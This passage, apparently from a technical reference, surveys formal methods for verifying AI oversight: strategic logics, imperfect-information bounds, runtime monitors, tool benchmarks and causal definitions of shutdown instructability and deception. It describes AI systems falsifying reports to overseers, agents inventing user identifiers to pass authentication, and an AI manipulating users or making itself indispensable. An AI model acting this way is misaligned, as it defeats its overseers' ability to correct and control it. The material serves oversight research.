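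The lower bound can also be too strict. In another example made up for this reference, O sets a code to 0 or 1 and later has to enter it at a prompt that does not show it. A wrong entry leads to harm. O can succeed by always setting 0 and always entering 0. But the prompt looks the same for both codes, so the lower bound requires a single entry that is right for both, which is impossible. The bound doesn't take into account that O's own strategy rules out the state where the code is 1. The designer can fix this by displaying O's choice at the prompt.

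Jamroga and colleagues find this defect in two benchmarks that other researchers had used, including the castles model, and their bounds are useless on both. They argue that such models are unrealistic anyway, because agents usually remember what they did a few steps ago.

### What each pair of answers means for C1

| Lower bound | Upper bound | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | C1 is true, and the computation supplies a rule for O and R |
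| false | false | C1 is false, even for overseers who see and remember everything |
| false | true | C1 may be true or false |
| true | false | the model or the software contains a mistake |

The small example gives the first pair. If the stop buttons were disconnected, it would give the second. Spending money on better screens would not help in that case, because O and R would fail even with perfect ones. O and R would need more power, such as a working button or a chance to intervene earlier.

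The game with two procedures and the code example both give the third pair, although C1 is false in one and true in the other. The user still learns that O and R could prevent harm if they saw everything, so any problem must lie in what they can observe. The designer can try giving O and R more memory, search for a strategy another way, or change the screens.

C2 denies an ability, so the bounds swap roles. To establish C2, a designer needs the upper bound on what A can force, which is the conservative check described earlier. If the lower bound shows that A can force a risk that O does not know about, C2 is false.

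### How often the bounds agree

Jamroga and colleagues tested the bounds on voting and on bridge endings, and compared them with an exact memoryless check by MCMAS. The voting test checks whether a coercer can ensure that everyone who finishes unpunished has voted for candidate 1. In the bridge model, the declarer has to win more than half the remaining tricks without seeing the opponents' cards. The bridge results are averages over 20 random deals, except for the largest game and the exact check, which each used a single deal.

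| Model | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bounds agree | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters | 225 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | yes | 15 s |
| 3 voters | 3,375 | 0.14 s | 0.03 s | yes | over 48 h |
| 4 voters | 50,625 | 23 s | 0.8 s | yes | over 48 h |
| Bridge, 8 cards | 310 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 100% | 2.4 h |
| Bridge, 12 cards | 12,626 | 0.16 s | 0.05 s | 100% | over 48 h |
| Bridge, 16 cards | 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | 100% | over 48 h |
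| Bridge, 20 cards | 2,443,467 | 76 h | 32 min | yes | over 48 h |
| Absent-minded declarer, 8 cards | 774 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s | 90% | over 48 h |
| Absent-minded declarer, 12 cards | 51,865 | 29 s | 2.5 s | 80% | over 48 h |

The absent-minded declarer does not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick. The bounds agreed on only 5 percent of these deals with 8 cards and 30 percent with 12 when an ordinary next step replaced the steadfast one. The steadfast step therefore matters a lot when an agent cannot see every move.

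The exact check is slow mainly when a strategy exists and MCMAS has to find it. With four voters, MCMAS took only 0.12 seconds to reject the false claim that a voter can avoid both punishment and voting for candidate 1.

These results are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The voting model records in each state everything the players have observed, which helps the lower bound. Jamroga and colleagues also report that the gap between the bounds grows for bridge decks of more than 20 cards. The main limitation for C1 is that every claim in these experiments concerns a single agent, so the experiments show little about two overseers with different screens, for whom the clusters can be large.

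### What a coercer can force and learn

The voting model is also a small study of informed control. A voter chooses candidate 1 or 2 and then either gives the coercer a proof of the vote or refuses. The coercer sees the proof, if there is one, but not the vote itself. A simple strategy is to spare only those who prove that they voted for candidate 1. Jamroga and colleagues show that this strategy makes two claims true:

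- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬K_c vote₁ → punished). The coercer c can ensure that the voter is eventually punished unless c has learned that the vote was for candidate 1.
- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(K_c vote₁ → ¬punished). The coercer can ensure that a voter who is known to have obeyed is not punished.

The coercer cannot force the vote itself, because a voter can choose candidate 2 and accept the punishment. But the coercer's decisions depend on what the coercer knows, whereas O in the small example presses without knowing whether there is a risk. The coercer can act on this knowledge because voters have an incentive to supply the missing information, since a voter who obeys but refuses to prove it is also punished.

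*Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) reports that STV, a prototype tool, implements the fixpoint bounds. STV also offers DominoDFS, a search through uniform strategies that skips a partial strategy if another one leaves fewer possible outcomes. Later versions are meant to handle larger voting models. *STV+AGR* (2022) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks one part of a system under assumptions about the rest. In its voting model, the coercer sees only each voter's reported vote or refusal to share it. *STV+Reductions* (2023) replaces a model with a smaller equivalent one when the model is large because independent events can happen in many orders.

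*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) also shrinks models, by matching the states of a large model with those of a smaller one. The matching preserves the truth of every ATL* formula for memoryless agents with imperfect information, under both the objective and subjective readings. The paper applies it to voting protocols that do not use encryption, including ThreeBallot.

*Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) describes an election in which voters can vote again after sharing a receipt. Even a genuine receipt then shows only how someone voted earlier, so a coercer can't rely on it to learn their final vote. An overseer faces the same problem if an AI can change its work after sending a correct report.

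Gurov and colleagues also extend two techniques to agents with memory. They prove that merging different orders of independent events does not change whether un-nested ability claims hold under perfect recall. And they adapt a construction based on the agents' knowledge into a sound but incomplete check, which can confirm claims like C1 but does not always give an answer.

### Repairing a strategy that guesses

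When the upper bound is true and the lower bound is false, the perfect-information strategy behind the upper bound can still be a good starting point. Jamroga and Kurpiewski search it for conflicts, which are pairs of states that look the same to the agent but in which it makes different moves. They then change the moves step by step. A change counts as an improvement if it removes conflicts without enlarging the set of reachable states, or shrinks that set without creating more conflicts.

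The small example shows how a perfect-information strategy can be repaired. With perfect information, O and R could press only in the risk state. O would then press at "private" if the call is external and wait if it is internal, but O cannot do this because its screen shows "private" in both cases. O can instead press in both cases, and R can press whenever its screen shows "external". This gives the strategy that makes C1 true.

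Jamroga and Kurpiewski tested their algorithm on goals an agent must eventually reach. In models where the agent confuses only a few states at a time, the algorithm found fully uniform winning strategies where DominoDFS and the fixpoint bounds consistently failed.

The algorithm always returns some strategy if a perfect-information strategy exists, but that strategy may contain conflicts or fail on some runs. The paper argues that looking for a "pretty good" strategy is sometimes a viable alternative to looking for an ideal one. This is reasonable when failures are accidental, but much less so when an AI may seek them out. In the game with two procedures, for example, always choosing procedure 1 works in three of the four states, but A can pick the fourth.

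### Parts of a model where nothing is hidden

The fixpoint bounds change the question but not the model. *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) instead cuts the model into sub-models in which the relevant agents have perfect information. Each sub-model keeps at most one of any two states that a coalition member cannot tell apart, and redirects every transition to a deleted state to a new state that the game never leaves.

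Each part has two versions. In the negative sub-model, no proposition is true in the new state, so leaving the part counts as failure. In the positive sub-model, every proposition is true there, so leaving counts as success. The method works only if the formula contains no negated propositions. The procedure therefore replaces ¬harm with a new proposition, "safe", that is true in exactly the original states where harm is false.

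Two preservation results connect these versions to the original model. If a claim is true in a negative sub-model, it is true in the same state of the original. The agents can tell all the kept states apart, so their strategy is automatically uniform, and it succeeds without relying on anything outside those states. If a claim is false in a positive sub-model, it is false in the original, because the agents fail even though they see everything and leaving the kept states counts as a win.

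The whole procedure goes through six steps:

1. Check the ability claims in the formula with memoryless uniform strategies, and label the states where they are true.
2. Replace the negated propositions.
3. Generate the pairs of sub-models.
4. Check the ability claims in each sub-model with perfect information and perfect recall, and copy the results to the original model as labels.
5. Replace each remaining ability operator with "on every run" and check the resulting formula. If it is true, the original formula is true. Then replace the operators with "on some run". If that version is false, the original formula is false.
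6. If there is still no answer, monitor the running system.

Step 5 uses CTL*, which allows more combinations of temporal operators than CTL. It relies on the facts that a coalition can guarantee any property that holds on every run and cannot guarantee one that holds on no run.

The paper's running example is a Mars rover. A mechanic checks its arm, mast or wheels, and the rover cannot tell which. The mechanic then either approves the rover or ends the mission. An approved rover has to drive left or right, photograph a rock and return to its starting point. It needs memory because it is in the same state before and after it takes the photograph but must act differently each time.

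The rover cannot complete the mission alone, since the mechanic can refuse approval, but the two can complete it together. The procedure generates three pairs of sub-models, one for each component that the mechanic might check. In the pair that keeps the wheels, the rover can photograph the rock and return, and the mechanic can choose the wheels and approve the rover. The claim that they can complete the mission together is therefore true in the negative sub-model and also in the original model. The tool settled this claim and two false ones in less than a second.

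In the small example, the sub-models do not settle C1. O cannot tell apart states with the same data, and R cannot tell apart states with the same destination, so a sub-model can keep at most two of the four working states. In the opening round, A can choose one of the deleted states. That counts as failure in the negative sub-model, so it cannot confirm C1. The positive sub-model cannot refute C1, because O and R can stay safe there. The procedure finds the right answer only because step 1 includes a memoryless check.

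A negative sub-model can confirm C1 only if O and R can keep the game among states that neither of them confuses. The rover and the mechanic can do this because the mechanic decides which component to check. In oversight, the AI often decides where the game goes next, so the method is less promising there. It does solve the code example, where the fixpoint bound failed. We can delete the prompt for code 1, and O can avoid that prompt by setting the code to 0.

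Positive sub-models add nothing to the perfect-information upper bound for refuting C1. If O and R have a winning strategy in the original model when they see everything, the same strategy wins in every positive sub-model, where leaving the sub-model also counts as a win.

### What a monitor can establish

A runtime monitor reads the events of a run as they happen. For a given temporal goal, it returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the goal, "false" if none does and "unknown" otherwise. Building a monitor can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula that expresses the goal, but running it takes time proportional only to the number of events.

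A monitor's verdict covers only the current run. C1 may still be true if harm occurs, because O may have forgotten to press, and it may be false even if the work ends without harm, because A may not have tried to cause any. Catta and colleagues prove only that a "true" verdict means all the agents in the model could achieve the goal if they worked together, and that a "false" verdict means at least one run violates the goal. For C1, a "true" verdict therefore means that O, R and A could jointly avoid harm, which a developer would have little need to prove.

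The paper's own example shows how weak this is. The claim is that the rover alone can get its arm checked. On the observed run, the mechanic happens to check the arm, so the monitor returns "true". But the claim is false, since the mechanic could have chosen the wheels. By the paper's preservation result, the positive sub-model that keeps the wheels already refutes it. The procedure doesn't detect this because step 4 records only the states where a claim succeeds, and there are none here.

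Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* that monitoring can refute a goal that must hold forever but cannot confirm it, because a violation may always come later. The definition used by Catta and colleagues does allow confirmation in some cases, because it considers only continuations that the model allows. In the small example, a monitor could return "true" once the work has halted for good.

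A monitor might be more useful for checking the assumptions behind a proof. If one of the other methods has shown that C1 is true and supplied a strategy, a monitor can raise an alarm when O or R departs from that strategy. It can also detect when A does something the model does not allow, in which case the proof no longer applies.

### Experiments and a comparison of tools

Catta and colleagues ran the procedure on larger models with several rovers and mechanics. It took about ten minutes on a model with 300 states. The number of sub-models can grow exponentially with the number of states, so much larger models would probably take too long to check.

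They also generated random models with 10 to 50 states and 2 to 8 agents, 10,000 for each level of imperfect information. The steps before monitoring gave a definite answer in almost 80 percent of cases. This share stayed about the same even when the agents could not tell any states apart. In that case, each sub-model keeps only one original state, so it can hardly contain an interesting strategy. The success rate may therefore be high mostly because many of the random questions were easy.

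The paper compares the procedure with the bounded-recall method from the previous section and with a method, published by Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone in 2023, that abstracts away the imperfect information. The 2023 method merges all the states in an equivalence class into a single abstract state and distinguishes transitions that must be possible from those that only may be. If the answer is undefined, it refines the abstraction and tries again. Unlike a sub-model, the abstract model deletes no states, but it loses the differences between the states it merges.

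| Claim | Bounded recall | Abstraction | Sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters can avoid punishment, 6 waiting rounds | false, 3–18 s | false, 135 s | false, 55 min |
| The same, 8 waiting rounds | false, 7–19 s (undefined for n = 7) | false, 139 s | false, 64 min |
| The same, 10 waiting rounds | over 2 h | false, 144 s | false, 71 min |
| The rover alone can complete its mission | undefined, 0.5 s | false, 2.0 s | false, 1.0 s |
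| The rover and the mechanic can complete it | true, 0.7 s | true, 3.2 s | true, 0.9 s |
| The rover and the mechanic can get the wheels checked | true, 0.03 s | undefined, 4.8 s | true, 0.4 s |

The bounded-recall times for the rover are for n = 1. With n = 2, that tool ran for more than two hours on each of these claims without returning an answer.

In one row, the bounded-recall tool found that the rover and the mechanic can complete the mission with n = 1, although the paper explains that this is impossible without memory. This is probably because the tool accepts only ATL, so the claim needs a separate ability operator for each stage of the mission. The rover can then choose a new strategy after taking the photograph, which makes memory unnecessary. If so, this row does not test how well the tools handle memory.

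No tool is best on every claim. The sub-model tool took far longer than abstraction on the voting claims, but it was the only tool that gave a definite answer for every rover claim. All three are sound but incomplete, so a user can run them side by side and accept the first definite answer, as long as they all check the same formula under the same semantics.

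## Applying the methods to learned AI agents

Every tool compared above starts from a finite model that somebody has written. The model lists the states, each player's moves and what each player observes, and a proof of C1 applies only to that model. If A has a move that the modeller left out, C1 may be true in the model even though the real overseers are powerless. Engineers can often read an ordinary program's possible moves from its code, but they cannot read them from the weights of a large neural network.

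### What the modeller has to get right

For C1, this matters less than one might expect. The formula leaves A unrestricted, so the modeller needs to know what A could do but does not have to predict what it will do. An agent that acts only through a fixed set of tools can do no more than those tools allow, whatever its training. If in doubt, the modeller can give A extra moves. These only make C1 and C2 harder to satisfy, so a proof in the more generous model still covers the real system. It is equally safe to assume that two states look the same to O when O could in fact tell them apart. (This argument is original to this reference.)

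Mistakes in the other direction are dangerous. The small example assumes that O's reports are accurate. If A writes them, it can report "public" in the risk state. O then waits, R presses alone, and the strategy used to prove C1 leads to harm. A modeller can also label a state wrongly. If an internal call passes private data to a mail server that forwards it, the label "no risk" is wrong even though the log entry "internal" is accurate. A model checker can't find either mistake, because both are in its input.

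Generosity also has a limit when the overseers depend on a learned component. Suppose a neural network reads A's files and decides whether O's screen shows "public" or "private". If the modeller assumes that the network may show either label in any state, O can learn nothing from the screen. To prove more, the modeller has to work out what the network shows in each state.

### Agents that perceive through a neural network

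*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) includes the neural network itself in the model. Each agent perceives through a neural network and chooses actions by programmed rules. In every round, the agents act, the environment changes, and each agent's network computes a new percept from the result. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each network computes a function made of linear pieces.

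States in this model contain real numbers, so there can be infinitely many of them. Earlier work by the same group showed that this makes verification undecidable for formulas without a time limit. The barrier for C1 is different, since it arises even in finite models. Akintunde and colleagues avoid the infinite-state barrier with a bounded logic, in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that group A can bring about φ at the k-th step.

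The methods translate each claim into a set of linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit records which of its two linear pieces applies. "Some move works" becomes a choice between sets of constraints, and "whatever the others do" becomes a separate copy of the next state for each of their moves. A solver looks for a starting state that violates the claim. If there is none, the claim is true for every starting state in the range, even if there are infinitely many. The complexity of this check lies between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME (the class of problems for which a machine can guess a proof of a "no" answer and verify it in exponential time).

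The experiment concerns two aircraft, each with a collision-avoidance system that issues one of nine advisories every second. Each system has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units, for a total of 2,835 hidden units. Each pilot has two accelerations to choose from. The solver checks whether the pilot of the first aircraft can ensure a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after k seconds. The table shows how long this took with all the constraints in a single program, by the second aircraft's starting height relative to the first.

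| Seconds ahead | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 4.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

Splitting the constraints into many smaller programs cut the time from 303 seconds to 59, but no run that used this approach finished a four-step check. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so even the longest check covers only a fifth of the encounter.

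A bounded version of C1 can be expressed in this logic, but its meaning is weaker because strategies need not be uniform. As in the default mode of MCMAS, a "yes" for O and R could therefore depend on guesses. The logic also lacks the knowledge operator that C2 needs. Applying the method to today's language models, which have billions of parameters, would require new mathematics, because their attention layers multiply inputs together and so are not piecewise linear.

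### Defenders who act on suspicion

Tools for hand-written models have improved a great deal since then. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for all of ATL* with perfect information and perfect recall. On a scheduling benchmark with six processes, the checker took 21 seconds, compared with almost 17 hours for an earlier tool built on MCMAS. If every run ends after a fixed time, it can use simpler automata. In that setting, it checked a model with over three million states in less than an hour and a half.

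Their cybersecurity scenario is close to an oversight problem. One attacker moves between five servers, and two automated defenders with a shared budget try to keep it out. A defender who monitors a server sees six indicators of what has happened there. A fixed heuristic converts these into a suspicion level of 0, 1 or 2, which determines which countermeasures the defender may use. The test looked for the smallest budget that guarantees that the attacker does not hold a server at the end of ten steps. The answer was 10 with the best of four heuristics, 12 with the second best and 14 with the other two. (The text describes the goal as protecting every server, but the printed formula mentions only one.)

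The suspicion levels stand in for imperfect information, which the tool does not support. They prevent a defender from wiping a server without evidence, but they do not make strategies uniform. If two servers look equally suspicious, the defenders may still choose the right one because the strategy can depend on the attacker's actual position. The reported budgets are therefore lower bounds for defenders who follow the same heuristic but cannot see the attacker.

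Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli justify the approximation on the grounds that ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable. But their attacks last a fixed number of steps, and C1 is decidable for runs of fixed length. An exact check is infeasible here because there are too many strategies.

### An operator who may not be paying attention

C1 assumes that O and R can always press, but it might be more realistic to assume only that O is probably alert. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a private profile, drawn at random before play begins, that limits which actions it can take. A formula can then require a coalition to have a strategy that achieves its goal with at least a given probability, whatever strategy the others use.

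Their introductory example is an arm-wrestling match. Player 1 is right-handed with probability 0.8 and otherwise left-handed. Player 2 is a determined right-hander with probability 0.75 or a determined left-hander with probability 0.15, and otherwise gives up when intimidated. Player 1 tries intimidation first, then competes with the stronger hand. Player 1 loses only to a determined opponent with the same strong hand, and so wins with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.37.

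This application to oversight is original to this reference. Suppose O is alert with probability 0.95 and R with probability 0.9, independently, and an overseer who is not alert can only wait. Both must press to stop the work, so they can prevent harm with probability at most 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The result depends heavily on the assumption that profiles last for the whole game. Suppose the work restarted after every successful stop. If profiles lasted, a pair that was alert at the beginning would prevent harm every time. But if each overseer's attention varied independently from one risk to the next, the chance of getting through ten risks would be only 0.855¹⁰, or about 21 percent.

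Model checking is decidable for this logic, even though strategies may use the whole history. Only facts fixed at the start are hidden, as in the example with eight files and public actions, so the algorithm only has to track which profiles are still possible. For a single ability claim, the problem is NEXP-complete, because the number of combinations of profiles can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty people with two profiles each have more than a million combinations, but O and R have only four. Ballot and colleagues show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of combinations is at most logarithmic in the number of transitions.

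Only the profiles are hidden in the logic, so it cannot represent O's limited screen. It also has no knowledge operator. An earlier logic, CapATL, has one for facts about profiles, but it lets agents choose their profiles and has no probabilities. So neither logic alone can express that O is probably alert and also knows of the risk.

### What engineers check in language-model agents

Engineers who verify agents built on language models mostly use simpler logics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) classifies 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Another nine rely on heuristics, such as asking a second language model to judge a plan, and only one uses a probabilistic model.

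The most common of these temporal logics, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes what must happen on a single run. It can express that authentication comes before data access or that a person approves each payment, but not that the person could have stopped the payment or knew what it was for. The study closest to C1 in the survey is about AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph of steps from an agent's workflow and checks it before deployment. The check takes under a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55 percent failed a policy on human approval gates, but a workflow can pass even if the person at the gate sees no useful information.

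The survey's classification has no category for ability or knowledge operators, and its search terms included temporal logic and model checking but not ability or knowledge. A repeat of its search in September found ten apparently eligible studies that the original search had missed. The survey does mention a tool that appeared in June 2026, after the main search had closed, and translates natural language into strategic temporal specifications. Searches made while planning this reference found no published use of a strategic logic to verify a condition like C2 or C3 for a deployed AI system. That is weak evidence that no such verification exists, since those searches were limited and companies may not publish such work.

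The survey also shows how often a formal description fails to match what people meant. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were syntactically valid in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. Newer models may do better, and planning problems are not safety rules, but even a good checker gives false assurance when the problem has been mistranslated.

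Agents can also find routes that the rules do not cover. In a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this finding as very uncertain because it rests on one study. A modeller still has good reason to give A every move its tools permit, including calls with made-up arguments.

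One way to avoid writing a model by hand is to learn it from records of past runs. ProbGuard, the probabilistic study in the survey, builds a Markov chain from such records and uses it to predict violations. In tests on autonomous driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. Such a model describes what the agent has tended to do. This makes it useful for warnings but unsuitable for C1, because an AI that has never muted its reports may still be able to do so.

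### Control as following shutdown instructions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from the AI's behaviour instead of the overseers' abilities. Their causal model has five main variables in a chain. The AI makes a first decision, which may influence whether the human requests shutdown. It then makes a second decision, which may determine whether it shuts down, and the outcome affects the human's utility. An AI's policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

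- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the AI and any subagents it has created shut down with probability 1. The definition tests this by setting the request to "shut down" in the model, even where the human would not have made it.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that continuing is worse, in expectation, than shutting down. The AI must ensure that this is so, for example by not deceiving the human.
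- Caution: shutting down always has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome. An AI that has made itself indispensable fails this condition.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the AI does the human no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

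An AI could also shut down at the right times without being under anyone's control. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. It still stops when the user would really want it to, because it can work out the user's values from the distorted requests. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot fails them. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it never leaves the human worse off than shutdown would, under any change to the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

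The definition does not rule out all manipulation. An AI might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the benefit outweighs the damage, a vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown.

### Belief and deception in causal models

Causal models can also define belief without a list of situations that O finds plausible. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) infers belief from behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that the statement is false. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not believe.

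In the small example, the causal definition gives different answers from B_O. Under the strategy that makes C1 true, O presses at every "private" report. O acts as if there were a risk, so by the causal definition O believes there is one, even when the call is internal and the belief is false. By the definition of B_O, this cautious operator has no belief either way. An operator who waits at "private", but would press on seeing an external call, believes by the causal definition that there is no risk. The causal definition suits learned agents, including AI systems that supervise others, because a researcher can test for a belief by changing what the agent observes. However, it cannot distinguish a belief from a precaution.

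The other difference is that C3 does not depend on A's intention. If A sends private data outside because that is the fastest way to finish a task, and O's false belief does not affect that choice, A has not deceived O in the causal sense. C3 is still false, because A can bring about a risk that O believes is absent. C3 therefore also rules out accidental deception and deception that A could commit but never does.

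### How the causal conditions compare with C1 to C3

| | C1 to C3 | Causal definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | may do anything the model allows | follows one given policy |
| The overseers | C1: have a strategy that works | behave as they actually do |
| Harm | C1: must never occur | may occur if benefits outweigh it |
| Inputs | states, moves and observations; for C3, what O finds plausible | probabilities, the AI's policy, the human's behaviour and, for control, the human's utility |
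| Checking | with perfect recall, C1 undecidable, C2 and C3 exponential | a finite calculation |

The last row follows from the structure of the causal models. Their variables have finitely many values and no cyclic dependencies, so each model covers a fixed number of decisions and a computer can add up all the cases. This may still take a long time, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

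A numerical example, original to this reference, shows how far the two approaches can diverge. Suppose only O can stop the work, a safe round is worth 1, harm is worth −1,000 and stopping is worth 0. If A makes an external call in one of every 100 "private" rounds, the expected value of continuing is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and a vigilant O must stop the work. If the rate is one in 2,000, the expected value is about 0.5, and a vigilant O may let the work continue, so harm will occasionally happen. C1 is true in both cases because O could always stop the work.

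Vigilance also requires less knowledge than C2. O can be vigilant without ever knowing that there is a risk, because an operator who always requests shutdown is vigilant even with a blank screen. Carey and Everitt point this out and add that better information would let the human request shutdown less often. Always requesting shutdown is also the strategy that makes C1 true too easily.

The human's utility, on which both vigilance and caution depend, is the hardest input to supply. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that finds the best policy satisfying all three conditions, but they acknowledge that anyone who could write down the human's utility could build an AI that maximises it. They suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalising actions with large or irreversible side effects. Whether these come close enough is an open question,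 because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1, which testing cannot establish. If a thousand independent tests showed no lapse, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the lapse rate is below about 0.3 percent in situations like those tested.
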